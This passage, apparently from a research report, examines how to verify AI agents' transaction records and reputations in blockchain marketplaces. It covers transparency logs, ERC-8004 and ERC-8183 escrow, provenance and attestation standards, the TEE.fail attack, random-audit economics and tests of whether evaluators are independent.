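A log also limits the damage from a stolen key. The thief can write any date on a forged receipt but can't backdate its entry in the log. Sello therefore uses the time of the log entry and rejects receipts logged after the service cancelled the key. Forgeries logged before the service noticed the theft remain valid.

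These checks don't show that the operator has returned every record a reader asked for. In Figuera's example, an operator returns ten receipts when there are twenty, and all ten pass every check. The reader could download the entire log and search it, or services could post to several independent logs. The operator could also sign a statement that its answer is complete, which would at least make a lie provable. An agent leaves no record in any log if it deals only with services that don't issue receipts.

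ERC-8004 avoids part of this problem because anyone can download all its feedback records from the blockchain. But those records don't include jobs that nobody rated. For supporting files, the registry stores only links and hashes, and if a file's owner deletes it, nobody can recover it from the hash.

Publishing a commitment in advance can prove when a decision was made, but failed decisions can still be left out of the record. In *ERC-8183*, a forum thread about the escrow standard of that name, one developer suggested that trading agents publish a hash of each decision before its outcome is known and reveal the decision later if they choose. This would prevent an agent from inventing successful trades afterwards. But a principal could commit to all 1,024 possible sequences of ten "up" or "down" forecasts, then reveal only the one that turned out to be correct. A buyer should therefore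 count unrevealed commitments as failures, though this doesn't help if the principal made each commitment from a separate address.

### Where software and images came from

Provenance standards define records of how a file was made. With in-toto, each party that helps produce a program signs a statement about its step. SLSA sets graded requirements for such records so that a user can trace a release to its source code and build system.

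In the xz attack, the attacker put the script that activated the backdoor in the release package but not in the public source code. A build record that tied every release to the source would have exposed the difference. But the attacker was a maintainer and could have added the script to the source as well. Build provenance proves where a program came from, but a program with an accurate record can still be malicious.

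C2PA does something similar for photographs, video and other media by attaching a signed history of how someone captured and edited the file. An agent might submit such a photograph to prove that a parcel arrived. In September 2025, a photographer showed that Nikon's Z6 III camera would sign an image it hadn't taken. He loaded a picture from elsewhere and used the camera's multiple-exposure mode to produce a signed file. Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked the cameras' certificates.

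The signature on that image was authentic, and nobody had altered the file after the camera signed it. Even a camera without this flaw will sign a photograph of a staged scene. A missing C2PA record means little, because many devices don't create one and many websites remove it.

### Attestation by hardware

Some computer chips can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to read or change. The chip computes a hash of the program and signs a report with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A buyer could use this report to check that the bookkeeping agent's published software produced a particular set of accounts.

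The report is evidence of which code ran, but it doesn't show that the code is good or that the bank statements it processed were real. The principal could also run the program fifty times and present only the best result.

All of this depends on the chip keeping its key secret. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to record the encrypted traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The recordings let them recover signing keys from fully updated Intel machines and use the keys to forge reports that passed verification. They also used the attack to undermine Nvidia's attestation for AI chips. Other researchers had recently defeated protections on servers with older memory, in one case with a device that cost about $50.

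These attacks require physical access to the server, and Intel and AMD don't promise protection against them. That may be acceptable to a company worried about remote hackers, but in a reputation system, the principal who wants to forge the report may own the server. Running the agent in a large cloud company's data centre reduces the risk, but an ordinary attestation report doesn't show where the chip is.

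### Proofs of computation

A cryptographic proof can show, without relying on a trusted chip, which model produced an output. The principal first publishes a short value that fixes the model's contents, then generates a proof that this model produced a given output from a given input. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the model.

The proof shows only that the calculation was done correctly. If a model misreads a $1,000 invoice as $10,000, there can still be a valid proof that it gave that answer. The proof also does not show that the invoice was genuine.

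Producing proofs for language models has also been expensive. The 2024 zkLLM paper reported that its system took just under 15 minutes to prove a single run of a model with 13 billion parameters. If a suitable chip costs $2 an hour, each proof costs about 50 cents, or fifty times the median x402 payment. Newer systems may be much cheaper, but an agent that uses another company's model can provide a proof only if that company cooperates.

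### Escrow with an outside evaluator

Someone who examines the work can judge things that can't be checked with signatures or proofs. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes an escrow system that gives this role to a person or program called the evaluator. The client creates a job, names the evaluator and deposits the price. The provider does the work and submits a hash or other reference to it. From then until the deadline, only the evaluator can release the payment to the provider or return it to the client. If the evaluator has done neither by the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund to the client.

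The client therefore can't take the work and immediately reclaim its money. But an evaluator working with the client can let the deadline pass so that the client gets the work and its money back, and the draft provides no appeal.

A completed job proves that the evaluator's address approved it and that the money moved. How reliably that approval shows the work was good depends on the evaluator's honesty and on what it could inspect. For example, an evaluator may be able to check that a set of accounts balances, but not that the company they describe exists.

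The draft also lets clients evaluate their own jobs, and its rules for creating a job don't require the client, provider and evaluator to be different parties. One principal could take all three roles, complete a hundred jobs and get its money back, minus fees. Crapis and colleagues recommend recording completed jobs as positive signals in systems such as ERC-8004, which would give the principal a reputation based on hiring itself. These jobs would create transactions on the blockchain, yet in the online discussion of De Rossi and colleagues' standard, the developer of a similar escrow system says that nobody can fake its scores because every data point is such a transaction.

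Tests so far have been small. In the *ERC-8183* thread, one developer reports asking Claude, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek to judge the same piece of work. Two accepted it and one found the evidence insufficient, so the evaluator rejected the work under its rule for split votes. One case isn't enough to tell how often such a panel is right. Another developer says in the same thread that an ERC-8183 system has been running on Base's main network since April 2026.

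### Evaluating a one-cent purchase

The median x402 payment, which Ramji and colleagues put at one cent, is too small to pay for an evaluation. One test version of ERC-8183 charged 0.5% of the price and gave 80% of that to the evaluator. On a $5 job, the evaluator would earn

$5 × 0.005 × 0.8 = $0.02

On a one-cent job, it would earn 0.004 cents, so it would have to evaluate 25,000 jobs to make a dollar.

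The developers of the test version then added a fixed fee, capped at the price of the job. With a two-cent fee, the provider would earn nothing from a one-cent job. The *ERC-8183* thread also mentions a minimum job size of $1, a hundred times the median payment.

Network fees add to the cost. A simple job requires at least five transactions: creating it, setting the price, depositing the money, submitting the work and giving the verdict. If each cost as much as submitting a rating on Base, they would come to 1.35 cents. With two cents for the evaluator, the total would be 3.35 cents. The price of the job would have to be at least 67 cents for these costs to be no more than 5% of it.

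In *Accidentally built ERC-8183*, a developer who runs a job market for agents recommends settling small jobs in batches off the blockchain and keeping the full escrow for larger ones. Batching saves fees, but clients then have to trust whoever keeps the accounts between settlements.

### How often to audit

Checking a random sample spreads the cost of evaluation over many jobs. Let G be what a principal gains from a fabrication, p the chance that an audit catches it, and L the penalty. If a caught cheat keeps none of the gain, audits deter fabrication when

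p × L > (1 − p) × G

The penalty therefore has to be more than (1 − p)/p times the gain. This ratio is also the average number of fabrications that a persistent cheat gets away with before an auditor catches one.

| Chance of being caught | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99 times the gain |
| 5% | 19 times the gain |
| 10% | 9 times the gain |
| 25% | 3 times the gain |
| 50% | the gain itself |

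The chance p is the share of jobs audited multiplied by the chance that an audit recognises a fabrication. If an auditor checks a fifth of all jobs and recognises half the fabrications in them, p is 10%. To deter a $100 fabrication, the penalty must then exceed $900, or $1,000 if the principal has already withdrawn the $100 and can keep it.

Random audits are affordable even for one-cent payments. If an evaluator charges two cents per check and checks one payment in a hundred, auditing costs an average of 0.02 cents per payment, or 2% of the payment. If audits detect every fabricated job they check, a $1 stake is just enough to deter a principal from fabricating one-cent jobs. But the stake is enough only if audits happen quickly. A principal that fabricated 1,000 jobs before the first audit could expect to keep about $9.90 and lose $1.

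#### When the cheat can leave

A penalty deters only if someone can collect it. Without a stake, a principal whose agent is caught loses no more than the identity is worth, which is the cost of registering again plus the extra income the old record would have earned. Rearranging the condition shows how often audits would have to succeed:

p > G / (G + L)

If the identity is worth $5, audits have to catch more than 95% of $100 fabrications to make them unprofitable. If the principal can replace the identity for a cent and loses no other income, audits have to catch more than 99.99%. With a $900 stake added to the $5 identity, a 10% chance of being caught is enough. The stake has to stay locked until the time for auditing the job has passed, or the principal can withdraw it and leave before being caught.

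Mistaken audits cost honest agents money. Suppose an auditor checks 10% of an honest agent's jobs and wrongly finds fabrication in 1% of those checks. With a $900 penalty, the agent loses an average of 90 cents per job. An appeal reduces this cost but requires another judge.

### Running the job again

For some computing jobs, an auditor can repeat the work and compare the results. In the discussion of De Rossi and colleagues' standard, the developer of the AgentChain system describes how it settles disputes without repeating the whole calculation on the blockchain. The worker puts down collateral and submits its result, which anyone can challenge for at least 24 hours. If someone does, the two sides compare their intermediate results in rounds, each time narrowing the disagreement to a smaller part of the calculation. For a job with four billion steps, 11 rounds are enough to find the disputed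 step. A program on the blockchain then checks that step, and the loser forfeits its collateral.

This can prove that a program gives a particular output for a given input, but not that the input was true. It also requires the calculation to give the same result each time, whereas a language model may give different answers to the same question, sometimes because of small differences between machines. The two sides would have to use the same model and settings, and their hardware would have to round numbers in the same way. Repeating a live web search may be impossible because the pages have changed.

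AgentChain's developer has connected it to ERC-8004's Validation Registry interface, but only on a test network. The registry still had no confirmed deployment on the three main networks in May 2026.

Even a working Validation Registry wouldn't by itself provide random audits. Under Ethereum's draft, the agent's owner or operator chooses both the job and the validator, so they could submit only jobs they knew would pass and send them to a lenient validator. For an audit to be random, someone else has to choose the jobs.

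### Testing whether sources are independent

Several confirmations add little if they all come from one party. The most useful check on customers is whether the seller's income returns to the account that funded them. This test exposed the circular payments on Base.

Timing can provide further evidence. Ling and colleagues measured how much each payer's activity varied over the day, with zero meaning equal activity at all hours. The median was 0.79 for customers of advertised services and 0.08 for payers in the fictitious group. If one payer is picked from each group, this measure tells them apart about 85% of the time. But a fabricator can program its agents to be less active at night, and an honest agent may work around the clock.

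Requiring more than one signal is safer. Ling and colleagues placed 85% of payments within linked groups, including the fictitious ones. When they did not count groups connected by only one signal as linked, the share fell to 72%. A relying party could treat those uncertain groups as possible duplicates without accusing anyone of fraud.

For documents, the relying party should trace each claim to its origin and count the origins. Two audit reports that rely on the same log from the principal count as one source. If the reports don't list their sources, the relying party can't assume that they are independent.

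A marketplace can test whether evaluators are independent by mixing cases whose answers it already knows into their work and checking whether they get the same ones wrong. Suppose two evaluators each get 100 of 1,000 test cases wrong. If their errors are unrelated, they should both be wrong on about 10 cases. If they are both wrong on 60, they probably share a model, a data source or an owner, and their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems. Hard cases can also cause shared errors, so the test cases should be of similar difficulty.

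Separate addresses don't show that evaluators are separate organisations. In the *ERC-8183* thread, one developer explains that his project uses different accounts to register agents, issue attestations and evaluate work, and that a single account funded all of them. Separating the roles is sensible security practice, because a thief who steals one key can't perform all of them. But a buyer who saw three addresses approve a job might mistake them for three independent parties.

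### Who checks the checkers?

Evaluators can be careless or corrupt, and some have a financial interest in approving work. Virtuals, the company behind the Agent Commerce Protocol marketplace, has a $1 million monthly incentive programme for agents that earn revenue. Forkast's *The machine as buyer: Virtuals ACP and the evaluator problem* points out that such rewards can make faking business profitable, and that the marketplace's records mean little if its evaluators have the same incentives as the agents they judge.

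One group building on ERC-8183 requires evaluators to put down a stake and assigns them to jobs at random, according to the *ERC-8183* thread. Evaluators with larger stakes are more likely to be selected, so splitting a stake among a hundred identities gains nothing. A minimum stake and a waiting period make disposable evaluators even more expensive.

Random assignment makes corruption less likely to succeed but doesn't prevent it. Suppose a principal secretly controls 30% of the total stake. It has a 30% chance of controlling a single evaluator. If a majority of three evaluators decides, its chance of controlling the result falls to 21.6%, and with seven, to 12.6%, but the client has to pay each additional evaluator.

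A colluding client and provider may also be able to repeat the random draw until they get an evaluator they control. Under ERC-8183, the client names the evaluator when it creates the job and can cancel the job until it deposits the money, so this works if the draw happens before the deposit. With 30% of the stake, they would need between three and four attempts on average. To prevent this, the client could name a program as the evaluator and have that program choose the judges after the work arrives.

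Systems such as AgentChain let anyone challenge a result, but people will check results only if it pays. If a check costs $1 and catching a fabrication earns $900, checking is profitable only when more than one job in 900 is fabricated. Once fraud becomes rarer than that, checkers lose money and stop, and fabrication becomes safer. A marketplace can keep them working by submitting false results of its own and paying whoever finds them. These tests also expose evaluators who approve everything, but not an evaluator who lies only for one accomplice and judges all other jobs honestly.
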